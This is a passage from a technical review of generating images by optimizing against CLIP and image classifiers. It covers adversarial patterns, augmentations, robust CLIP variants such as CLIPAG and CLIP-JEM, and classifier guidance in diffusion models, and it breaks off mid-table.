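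Other images contained things not mentioned in the prompt. In three separate attempts, "A beautiful landscape" produced an image that an automatic filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. None of the 20 words closest to the prompt's embedding seemed unsafe, but several of those closest to the image's embedding did. An image can therefore score highly against a harmless prompt while its embedding is also close to unrelated, offensive words. The filter flagged 94 of 100 images made from one actress's name using OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 43 using a CLIP trained on the public collection LAION-2B. The search and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Kazemi and colleagues attribute it to the training data. The filter is also a learned model and may make unusual errors on synthetic images.

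Kazemi and colleagues also suggest that more training data improves the images. They compared three CLIP models with the same type of image encoder, trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million image–text pairs, and found that the two smaller training sets gave poor images. The training sets also differed in content, and the comparison consists only of pictures, so the evidence for an effect of scale is only suggestive.

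### Three-dimensional objects and larger models

Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, tested augmentations on the harder problem of generating three-dimensional objects. Their search renders a three-dimensional grid from a random direction and adjusts the density and colour of its points to raise the image's CLIP score. Without augmentations, the results were noisy and incoherent, even though the same object had to score well from every side.

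Different augmentations removed different faults. Random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out areas produced suitable textures but spread them over scattered points. Placing random backgrounds behind the object made it more compact and continuous. Combining the two approaches gave objects that matched the prompt more clearly. Random perspective changes removed stray background texture from an apple tree but made a plate of food look too smooth.

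Augmentations could also stop the search from starting. When they were used without an extra term encouraging matter near the centre, the grid stayed empty and the gradients were close to zero. Lee and Chang suspect that augmentations make the score less smooth, so an empty grid has no direction in which to improve. *FuseDream* argues instead that averaging over augmentations makes the score smoother. Averaging a fixed score over many small shifts should smooth it, but each step uses only a sample of augmentations, and random backgrounds change the image far more than small shifts do.

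The choice of CLIP model mattered as much as the augmentations. Two models with convolutional image encoders produced very noisy objects, while two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, produced more coherent ones. The largest model, ViT-L/14, produced noisy objects again. Lee and Chang suggest that adversarial images become easier to find beyond a certain model size, but they tested only one model that large, so the cause could be something else. Combining guidance from ViT-L/14 and a smaller model often gave finer detail than using either alone, though it made one object, a pizza, worse. A pattern must raise both models' scores to get the full benefit, which rules out some patterns that exploit only one model.

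They also measured how far the results depended on the guiding model. For each of 153 prompts, they checked whether CLIP matched images of the finished object to the correct prompt, using both ViT-B/16, which had guided the search, and ViT-B/32, which had not. Dream Fields, an earlier method, represents the scene with a neural network instead of an explicit grid.

| Method, guided by ViT-B/16 | Correct according to ViT-B/16 | Correct according to ViT-B/32 |
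|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid of adjustable values | 90.85% | 83.01% |
| Grid whose values come from a small network | 98.69% | 88.24% |

Dream Fields scores slightly higher than the grid of adjustable values when evaluated with the guiding model, but 23 points lower when evaluated with ViT-B/32. The guiding model's scores are therefore a poor measure of the results it guided, even when comparing methods that already use constraints. ViT-B/32 is a better check but not an independent one, since OpenAI trained both models on the same data.

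### A sum of images at many resolutions

Direct Ascent Synthesis, by Fort and Whitaker, replaces the gradual enlargement with a search at all resolutions at once. It expresses the image as a sum of layers $P_r$, each a small image of $r$ by $r$ pixels that the program enlarges to full size:

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The first layer is a single colour for the whole image, and the last has one value for each colour channel of every pixel. The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. At each of 100 steps, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in either direction, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It scores the copies with three versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, one from OpenAI and two trained by others on different data, and averages the gradients. To avoid empty borders after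 a shift, it works on a larger, 336-by-336-pixel image and crops the centre at the end.

The layers can represent any image, because the finest one can do so by itself. With one layer at every resolution from 1 to 224, they contain about 11.3 million values, 75 times as many as the finished image. They change the direction of each optimization step, as the Fourier basis does in feature visualization.

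Suppose every pixel has the same gradient $g$. A value in the finest layer affects one pixel, so its gradient is $g$. The single value in the coarsest layer affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is $50{,}176g$, and a step in that layer changes the brightness of the whole image 50,176 times as much as a step in the finest layer. If the gradient instead alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard, the positive and negative values cancel within each coarse cell, and only the finest layers change much. Broad shapes and colours therefore develop long before fine patterns.

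Fort and Whitaker compare three images. Optimizing the pixels directly produces an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and several CLIP models produces some structure but no coherent scene. When the image is also represented as a sum of layers at different resolutions, the result looks natural. They report that the layers and augmentations are both necessary, while the second and third CLIP models help only marginally. Some other CLIP models worked particularly badly, and they could not identify why.

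They also found that the power in a generated image falls with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs, and take this as a sign that the method leads to images that make sense to people. A rough calculation suggests that the layers would produce this pattern anyway. A layer of $r$ by $r$ values can represent waves with up to $r/2$ cycles across the image, and it multiplies their gradient by about $(224/r)^2$. For a wave with $f$ cycles, where $f$ is well below 112, the layers together multiply the gradient by about

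$$\sum_{r > 2f} \left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2f}$$

The size of the change thus falls as $1/f$, and its power as $1/f^2$, even if the gradient is white noise. So a natural spectrum is weak evidence that the image shows anything.

The rest of the evidence is mostly selected pictures: 18 images for varied prompts, four versions each of a volcano and of Cambridge in winter, and some flags, edits and reconstructions. These show that the method can produce recognizable images from a frozen CLIP, but not how often it succeeds. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between runs and prompts.

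### A small network that draws the picture

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, provide measurements. Their search adjusts the weights of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, while CLIP stays frozen. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved networks of this general kind in 2014 and obtained mostly unrecognizable patterns, so the encoding alone cannot explain the better results. The new method adds several constraints:

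1. It searches a collection of captioned photographs for the caption closest to the prompt, and trains the small network to reproduce a blurred copy of that photograph. This training also makes the picture less sensitive to small changes in the weights.
2. It rotates the prompt's embedding toward the region where CLIP places images, using 256 similar image–caption pairs. Text and image embeddings otherwise occupy somewhat different regions.
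3. Over 400 steps, it moves the highest learning rate from layers that control coarse features to those that control finer ones.
4. At each step, it averages the embeddings of 32 augmented copies and draws the result toward the embeddings of a few real photographs related to the prompt.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their results include FID, for which lower is better, and the inception score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The CLIP scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

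| Method | FID | Inception score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Fort and Whitaker, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, random starting weights | 92.7 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full method | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

The version with random starting weights also omits the rotation and the related photographs. For comparison, three generators trained to make images from text had FIDs between 12.2 and 27.5, and a method that first makes CLIP more robust had an FID of 42.3.

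The highest CLIP score in the table comes with the second-worst FID. An ablation on 1,000 captions shows the same conflict within one method. Removing the robust start, the rotation or the related photographs raised the CLIP score from 38.8 to between 43.0 and 49.5, but also raised FID from 107.1 to between 111.3 and 121.0. Removing the schedule for coarse and fine layers made both scores worse, with FID rising to 185.1 and the CLIP score falling to 30.5, while the inception score hardly changed. The individual effects are uncertain because the text describes each run as removing one component, but the table's labels suggest that two of the first three runs also lacked the schedule.

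The figures for Direct Ascent Synthesis come from a competing team and may understate its performance. With one CLIP model, its CLIP score was 22.7 on MS-COCO but 38.1 on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, which suggests that something went wrong in the first test. D'Orazio and colleagues made several images for the same prompt, and the variance between pixel values was 0.006 for Direct Ascent Synthesis and 0.045 for their own method. By this measure, repeated runs of Direct Ascent Synthesis differ little, although Fort and Whitaker present theirs as evidence of diversity.

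### Spelling out the prompt

When a search can no longer raise the score with noise, it can still do so by writing the prompt in the picture. Frans and colleagues found letters resembling "Yeti" in a drawing of a yeti taking a selfie, and their drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word many times.

Written words have a strong effect on CLIP. In March 2021, OpenAI showed that a handwritten label could make CLIP misclassify an object. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted a handwritten label naming the correct class onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent. A label naming the wrong class could make CLIP identify a dog as a bird.

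Small pixel changes across the whole image could still override the label. When Fort altered only the label's pixels, the attack often failed. He also took a label reading "deer" that had been altered to make CLIP answer "automobile" and moved it onto new photographs. CLIP then chose the class that the photograph showed instead of either of those.

Augmentations are a poor defence against written words. A word stays legible after a small shift, a change of colour or moderate noise, and large letters consist of coarse shapes that a sum of resolutions can easily produce. The usual remedy is a negative text target. With target texts $p_i$ and weights $w_i$, the search maximizes

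$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(V(x),\, T(p_i)\big)$$

and gives the unwanted text a negative weight. Frans and colleagues used "Words and text" with a weight of −0.3, and the new drawing for "Hashtag" had fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media. Fort and Whitaker used "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of −0.3 for most pictures and −0.6 for the volcano and Cambridge. They also subtracted "multiple exposure" to stop the search from stacking several images on top of one another.

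A negative target only helps against a fault that someone has noticed and can describe. Frans and colleagues found that many negative prompts had little effect, and could not find a general one, such as "a low-quality drawing", that reliably improved the results. D'Orazio and colleagues link the written words in images to the gap between text and image embeddings, so their rotation of the target may address the cause more directly.

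An image that spells out the prompt is a different failure from noise. A photograph of a sign that reads "Yeti" has some connection to the word, and captions on the internet often repeat text that appears in the image, so a high score for such a picture is partly justified. The score measures how well an image and a text belong together, but the user wanted to see the thing the text describes.

### Whether CLIP contains a generator

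Fort and Whitaker conclude that every discriminative model, meaning one trained to classify or match inputs rather than produce them, contains the beginnings of a generative model. On this view, CLIP already contains the knowledge needed to make pictures, and earlier searches failed because they used it badly.

Their method supports part of this claim. The layers, shifts and noise are the same for every prompt, so whatever makes one picture a volcano and another a street in Cambridge has to come from CLIP. When Lee and Chang changed the CLIP model but kept the constraints almost the same, some models gave coherent objects and others gave noise. This suggests that the constraints don't supply all the realism.

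However, the same CLIP models give high scores to noise and to meaningless arrangements of strokes. A generator in the usual sense produces plausible images on its own, which requires some version of the $\log p(x)$ term that the plain search leaves out. CLIP's score indicates which images fit a text but does not reliably favour natural images over unnatural ones. In D'Orazio and colleagues' ablation, most of the constraints improved realism while lowering the CLIP score.

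D'Orazio and colleagues retrieve photographs, which complicates the question further. They describe the starting image as only an accelerator, because their method still beats Direct Ascent Synthesis without the starting image, the rotation and the related photographs. But removing all three makes the FID 20 points worse. In another test, they started from a picture unrelated to the prompt, such as a lake for a prompt about oranges. The final image still showed what the prompt described, but its colours and layout partly followed the starting picture.

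The evidence is consistent with CLIP supplying most of the images' content and the constraints supplying much of their natural appearance. Running the same search with an untrained CLIP would help measure the constraints' contribution, since any natural appearance in those images would have to come from the constraints.

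## Adversarially trained classifiers and CLIP models as judges

Researchers can run the same search against an ordinary judge and an adversarially trained one. Because only the judge differs, any difference between the resulting images must come from the judge.

### Training on worst-case images

Ordinary training lowers the average error on labelled photographs. Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst slightly altered version of each photograph:

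$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the photograph and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Some researchers limit the change to each pixel value. Others limit the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. No program can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so each training step approximates it:

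1. Take a few gradient steps that change the photograph so as to raise the error.
2. After each step, shrink the total change if it exceeds $\epsilon$.
3. Update the weights to lower the error on the altered photograph, using the original label.

Adversarial training uses each image's label to correct the classifier, while gradient ascent on an image includes no such correction. If a faint pattern raises the score for "ostrich" on a photograph of a bus, adversarial training lowers that score again.

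For a small L2 limit, the worst-case error is roughly $L + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2$, so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on large gradients. It also discourages reliance on many weak signals. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the sum of 10,000 weak measurements is almost never wrong until an attacker lowers each one by 0.1. A single stronger measurement that averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, also with a standard deviation of 1, is right 97.7 percent of the time, and the same attack reduces this only to 97.1 percent. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong measurement, which makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs.

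### Plain ascent on one robust classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels out of 256. They made images by gradient ascent on a class's log-probability, without augmentations, a generator or a penalty on unnatural images.

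Ascent from a fixed start always gives the same result, so they drew a random start for each image. They measured the average photograph of the class and how its pixel values vary together, then sampled from a normal distribution with the same mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$. For ImageNet, they did this at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the sample. The search then took 60 steps and stayed within an L2 distance of 40 from the start:

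$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2 \le 40} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

These starts are a rough image prior, because they have the typical colours of the class and similar values in neighbouring pixels. Santurkar and colleagues do not show what an ordinary classifier produces from the same starts. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) later compared strong attacks on an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. The robust network's gradients changed the images to fit the target class, while the ordinary network's gradients produced meaningless changes.

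The same classifier score, with small additions, served for several other tasks:

- To fill a hole in a photograph, the search raised the score for the photograph's class and penalized changes outside the hole.
- To turn a horse into a zebra, the researchers trained a robust classifier on only those two animals and raised the zebra score.
- To sharpen a small image, they enlarged it and raised its class score while staying close to the enlarged version.
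- To turn a rough sketch into a picture, they started from the sketch and raised the score for a chosen class.
- To paint grass or sky into part of an image, they raised the activation of a single unit instead of a class score.

They showed randomly selected test images for most of these tasks, which are better evidence than hand-picked ones. Their sharpening was only slightly better than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, scoring 21.53 decibels compared with 21.30.

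In one of their failures, a horse and zebra classifier trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, instead of an L2 limit, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses did not work as expected. Blue sky is easy to see and survives small changes to the pixels, so adversarial training does little to stop a network from relying on it. The same would apply to the arms attached to dumbbells in DeepDream's images.

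### A high Inception Score from adversarial images

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with photographs and with those of two GANs, BigGAN and WGAN-GP. The table gives the Inception Scores.

| Dataset | Training photographs | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN on Inception Score but is clearly worse on FID, with 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The Inception Score depends on the confidence of another frozen classifier, and optimizing images against the first classifier is likely to raise that confidence as well. Resolution also affects the comparison. BigGAN scored 233.1 with images 256 pixels wide but only 166.5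 at 128, while the robust classifier's images were 224 pixels wide.

The ImageNet result therefore doesn't show that the images are more realistic than BigGAN's. The presence of recognizable objects in random samples from plain ascent is stronger evidence.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients: following the gradient changes the image in ways that people see as the target class. Ganz and Elad credit Tsipras and colleagues with discovering it in robust classifiers. Adversarial training is not the only way to get it. Randomized smoothing replaces a model's output $f(x)$ with its average over noisy copies of the input:

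$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+n)\big]$$

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found aligned gradients in smoothed classifiers in 2019. Ganz, Kawar and Elad reported in 2023 that, conversely, training a network to have aligned gradients makes it more robust.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the property to the features the network uses. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on patterns too faint to see, so a large change in the score requires a visible change in the image. This doesn't explain why the change should look like a dog, because a network could in principle respond to large shapes that mean nothing to people.

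In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju attribute these gradients to robustness off the data manifold, the thin region of image space where natural images lie. A small move along the manifold turns one plausible photograph into another, while a move off it adds something that photographs don't contain.

A simplified calculation shows why this distinction could matter. Split the gradient into a part $g_\parallel$ along the manifold and a part $g_\perp$ pointing off it. The penalty from adversarial training is then about

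$$\epsilon \sqrt{\lVert g_\parallel \rVert^2 + \lVert g_\perp \rVert^2}$$

Telling photographs apart requires $g_\parallel$, but training can shrink $g_\perp$ without changing the network's outputs on them. If $g_\parallel$ has length 1 and $g_\perp$ has length 10, about 99 percent of the gradient's squared length comes from $g_\perp$, which points off the manifold. If training reduces the length of $g_\perp$ to 0.1, that share falls to about 1 percent, and following the gradient mostly leads from one plausible image to another.

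This explanation accounts for the direction of the gradient, which general smoothness cannot. Dividing every logit by 100 makes the model smoother, since all the logit gradients become 100 times smaller, but they still point the same way. However, if robust training removed only sensitivity off the manifold, it would not reduce accuracy on photographs. It reduces that accuracy considerably, which better fits the loss of weak but predictive signals, although limited network capacity could also contribute. Robust training probably both reduces off-manifold sensitivity and discards weak signals. The manifold argument is also weaker for a search that starts from noise, because noise is already far from any photograph.

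Srinivas and Fleuret's idea of an implicit density in the logits suggests another possibility, that robust training might bring this density closer to the distribution of real images, so that ascent partly includes the missing $\log p(x)$. Their penalty on large gradients did make ascent images easier for a second classifier to identify.

### Making CLIP robust

CLIP is harder to train adversarially because its abilities come from 400 million image–text pairs and very large batches. Brief further training on attacked images could erase much of what it learned. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad therefore used a small L2 limit of 1.5, about one brightness level per pixel value, and kept the text encoder frozen. At each step, they altered each photograph to lower its CLIP score against its caption, then trained the image encoder to raise that score.

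Randomized smoothing, tried first on the ordinary CLIP, made the gradients look more like the prompt, but less so than adversarial training did. This partial success helps explain why adding noise before each scoring step works as an augmentation, since both average over noisy copies of the image.

The robust CLIP was tested as a judge with CLIPDraw, which draws with curved strokes. CLIPDraw made drawings for 100 prompts, using either the ordinary CLIP or the robust one. Two other CLIP models then tried to match each drawing to its prompt. Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

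| Judge during the search | Augmentations | Matched by a ConvNeXt CLIP | Matched by a ViT-H/14 CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentations, drawings optimized against the ordinary CLIP gave another CLIP model almost no usable information. Switching to the robust judge helped a great deal, but adding augmentations to the ordinary CLIP helped more. With augmentations, the robust judge added very little, as measured by ViT-H/14. A learned predictor of aesthetic ratings scored the CLIPAG drawings higher in 78 percent of pairs without augmentations and 66 percent with them. This predictor also used CLIP embeddings, so none of these measurements is independent of CLIP.

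Ganz and Elad used augmentations again when they optimized pixels with CLIPAG. They also sampled starting images from a simple statistical model of small photographs and chose the one that best matched the prompt. With both techniques, they reached an FID of 42.3 on MS-COCO.

### Why CLIPAG still needed augmentations

Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, measured how much CLIPAG depended on the augmentations. They trained a larger version, whose FID was 47.6 with the augmentations and 82.0 without. They concluded that its gradient on a single view of an image did not contain enough information to produce realistic pictures.

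Adversarial training offers a likely reason. It teaches the encoder to keep giving high scores to slightly damaged photographs, but it never shows the encoder an image that began as noise. Their new model, CLIP-JEM, adds such images to the training. Each step works as follows:

1. Attack the photographs with an L2 limit of 3 and train the encoder to match them to their captions anyway.
2. Start from random noise and take 50 steps that raise the current encoder's score for the same captions.
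3. Add the resulting images to the batch as wrong answers, and train the encoder to score the real photographs higher.

CLIP-JEM combines the errors from the attacked photographs and the wrong answers in one weight update. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier done something similar by retraining classifiers on fooling images. CLIP-JEM generates new wrong answers at every step, so the encoder cannot succeed just by learning to recognize the style of an old batch.

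The table shows results on 30,000 MS-COCO captions. The CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, come from a ViT-B/32 model.

| Judge | Augmentations | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-Large | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-Large | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-Large | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |

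With the same architecture and no augmentations, the extra training reduces FID from 82.0 to 26.7. This is strong evidence that changing the judge can replace augmentations, at least by this measure. The ViT-B/32 version has the highest CLIP score but the second-worst FID. Its CLIP score may be inflated because the model that computed the scores has the same architecture. Ganz and Elad report a visible grid in the ViT-B/32 version's images, which they attribute to the way vision transformers divide an image into blocks.

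In short training runs, penalizing the generated images without adversarial training produced no meaningful pictures, while adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic ones.

CLIP-JEM also separates noise from fitting photographs better than ordinary CLIP does. Ganz and Elad took noise images and photographs edited to fit a text, then attacked both by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. Under ordinary CLIP, the attack raised the average score for noise from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as the 0.303 for unattacked edited photographs. Under CLIP-JEM, attacked noise scored 0.096 and unattacked edited photographs scored 0.202. The attack was much weaker than a full search, but it directly tests for the central failure, in which noise scores as high as a fitting photograph.

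Two other faults remain. Repeated runs for the same prompt give similar pictures, and CLIP-JEM does poorly on prompts that specify the relative positions of objects. Ganz and Elad attribute the second fault to CLIP itself.

### Ordinary and robust CLIP with 32 views

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary and robust CLIP models under two kinds of search. The robust models were trained with one of two methods, FARE or TeCoA, on ImageNet photographs attacked by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked photograph the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. TeCoA trains it to match the attacked photograph to its class name.

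The plain search started from a grey image with slight noise and took 500 steps to raise the CLIP score. The ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the robust models produced recognizable features of the prompt. The other search averaged over 32 augmented views with random shifts, colour changes and blanked-out areas. With this search, even the ordinary CLIP produced readable images, but those from the robust models were clearer and had much less fine noise. This search also ran for 1,000 steps and used a different optimizer, so it is harder to compare the two searches than to compare the judges within each.

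The researchers assessed these pictures themselves, but a related experiment produced numerical results. Starting from noise, the researchers searched for images with the same embeddings as 100 photographs. Images made with the ordinary CLIP had a similarity to the originals of 0.99 when measured with that model, but only 0.07 when measured with DINO, a vision model without a text encoder. Images made with the FARE model scored 1.00 when measured with FARE and 0.43 with DINO. The robust model's images therefore preserved much more that an unrelated network could detect.

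Robust CLIP models also agreed with people more often about which of two images is more similar to a third. On NIGHTS, a dataset of such judgments, accuracy rose from 87.2 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt CLIP to 90.6 percent with FARE and 92.3 percent with TeCoA. The NIGHTS images were synthetic but not optimized against these models, so the result doesn't show whether the models and people would agree about optimized images.

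Fort and Whitaker's Direct Ascent Synthesis makes natural-looking images with ordinary CLIP models, which suggests that a robust judge isn't necessary. Croce and colleagues' results with 32 views are compatible with this, since ordinary CLIP produced readable images there too, but they also indicate that the judge's robustness makes a difference.

The two teams also had different goals. Fort and Whitaker wanted to make pictures, so any search that works is acceptable. Croce and colleagues wanted to see which images maximize the CLIP score itself, and they note that averaging over many views changes the quantity being measured. Ordinary CLIP still gives high scores to noise on a single view, even after a search with augmentations succeeds.

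Based on the available figures, robust judges seem to lead to more realistic images. CLIPAG's FID is far better than the one D'Orazio and colleagues measured for Fort and Whitaker's Direct Ascent Synthesis, though that measurement may understate the method's performance. A fairer test would run Direct Ascent Synthesis with an ordinary and a robust version of the same CLIP model.

### What robustness costs

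Santurkar and colleagues' robust ImageNet classifier was only 45 percent accurate, compared with about 57 percent for AlexNet, a much older and simpler network. Croce and colleagues' later CLIP models lose less accuracy on ImageNet, but they also lose accuracy on other datasets. The table gives their ConvNeXt models' accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets, with attacks limited to a change of 4/255 per pixel value.

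| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 62.6% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose class names it uses in training, and worse on other datasets. A judge that must score arbitrary prompts needs the broader knowledge, so a loss of 11 to 15 points on those datasets is a real disadvantage. Attacks also still make the FARE model misclassify more than three quarters of ImageNet photographs, even with changes no larger than those used in training.

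Training takes longer too. Santurkar and colleagues used seven attack steps for every weight update, so each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. CLIP-JEM adds 50 ascent steps for its generated images, and its largest version took ten days to train on eight A40 GPUs. Starting from an existing CLIP model keeps the total computation manageable. Croce and colleagues did this and needed only two passes through ImageNet.

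### Searching far beyond the training limit

Adversarial training uses only small changes to photographs, but image generation by optimization makes much larger ones. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues limited changes to an L2 distance of 3 during training and 40 during the search, about 13 times as far. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.5 and 30, a factor of 60. Croce and colleagues' training limit of 4/255 per pixel value corresponds to an L2 distance of at most 6.1, and their search allowed a distance of up to 100.

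The min-max problem does not determine the scores at those distances. The readable images are evidence that robustness often generalizes beyond the training limit, but a different search could still find high-scoring noise. Salvatore and colleagues found high-scoring noise for most classes even with highly robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, whereas Santurkar and colleagues present readable CIFAR-10 images from a network trained seven years earlier.

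The difference may arise because Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and stopped at the confidence threshold, while Santurkar and colleagues started from the typical colours of the class and continued for 60 steps. If so, robust classifiers still accept many unrecognizable images, and the choice of starting and stopping points helps the search avoid them.

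## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Gradient ascent on a classifier leaves out $\log p(x)$, which measures how plausible the image is. A diffusion model trained on photographs can estimate the gradient of this term, and classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient to that estimate at every sampling step. Experiments with guidance therefore show how far a flawed classifier can misdirect the search while a strong prior keeps pulling the image back toward photographs.

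### Adding a judge to the denoising steps

A diffusion model learns from photographs mixed with random noise. At noise level $t$, the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to about 0 for pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise, uses the prediction to remove a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this, often 250 times or more, until a clean image remains. The prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ also shows how to change a noisy image to make it more probable:

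$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Diffusion papers call this gradient "the score", which is unrelated to the score that a judge gives an image.

To steer the process toward a class $y$, the program needs the gradient of $\log p(x_t|y)$ instead. Bayes' rule splits it in two:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t|y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

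The diffusion model supplies the first term, and a classifier supplies the second, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the "adversarial gradient". In practice, researchers multiply the second term by a scale $s$.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the following procedure:

1. Start with an image of pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the next, slightly less noisy image.
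3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the classifier's log-probability for the chosen class.
4. Draw the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu + s\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

The shift in step 4 comes from treating the log-probability as linear over one short step. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function with slope $sg$ moves its mean by $s\Sigma g$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The procedure has the same three components as the update rule that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2016.

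An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so it can give little useful guidance in the early sampling steps, when the image is mostly noise. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images, and gave it the noise level as an extra input.

### What a larger scale does

Multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by $s$ amounts to raising the probability to the power $s$. The sampler then aims at the distribution

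$$p_s(x|y) \propto p(x)\, p(y|x)^s$$

With $s = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. A larger $s$ gives the judge more weight relative to the prior.

Suppose an unguided diffusion model produces three kinds of image that a classifier might label "corgi". Clear portraits of corgis make up 1 percent of its output, and the classifier assigns them a "corgi" probability of 0.9. Street scenes with a small corgi make up 3 percent and get 0.3. Foxes make up 0.01 percent, and the classifier wrongly assigns them 0.99. The table shows how guidance would divide the output among these three kinds.

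| Scale | Clear portraits | Street scenes | Misjudged foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97.5% | under 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 46% | under 0.01% | 54% |

At a guidance scale of 10, the street scenes have almost disappeared, although they are correct pictures of corgis. At 50, the foxes outnumber the portraits. The prior makes the foxes a hundred times rarer than the portraits, but the classifier assigns the foxes a probability of 0.99 and the portraits 0.9, and the ratio of those probabilities raised to the fiftieth power is about 117.

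Noise is much harder to reach this way. By the earlier estimate from file sizes, the guidance scale would have to be about four million before a rise in the classifier's probability from 0.9 to 0.9999 could outweigh the implausibility of noise. A good prior should therefore rule out noise at any ordinary scale, but it protects much less against plausible pictures of the wrong thing.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) illustrate the loss of variety with three classes of points in two dimensions. Each class begins as a round Gaussian cloud. As the guidance scale rises, each class moves away from the other two and most of its points crowd into a smaller region.

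### Fidelity against diversity

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on ImageNet with two kinds of diffusion model. An unconditional model is trained on photographs without labels, so only the classifier steers its images toward a particular class. A conditional model also receives the class label. Their measures included precision, the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by photographs, and recall, the share of photographs that fall in the region occupied by generated images. A separate network's activations define both regions. The table gives their results for images 256 pixels wide.

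| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
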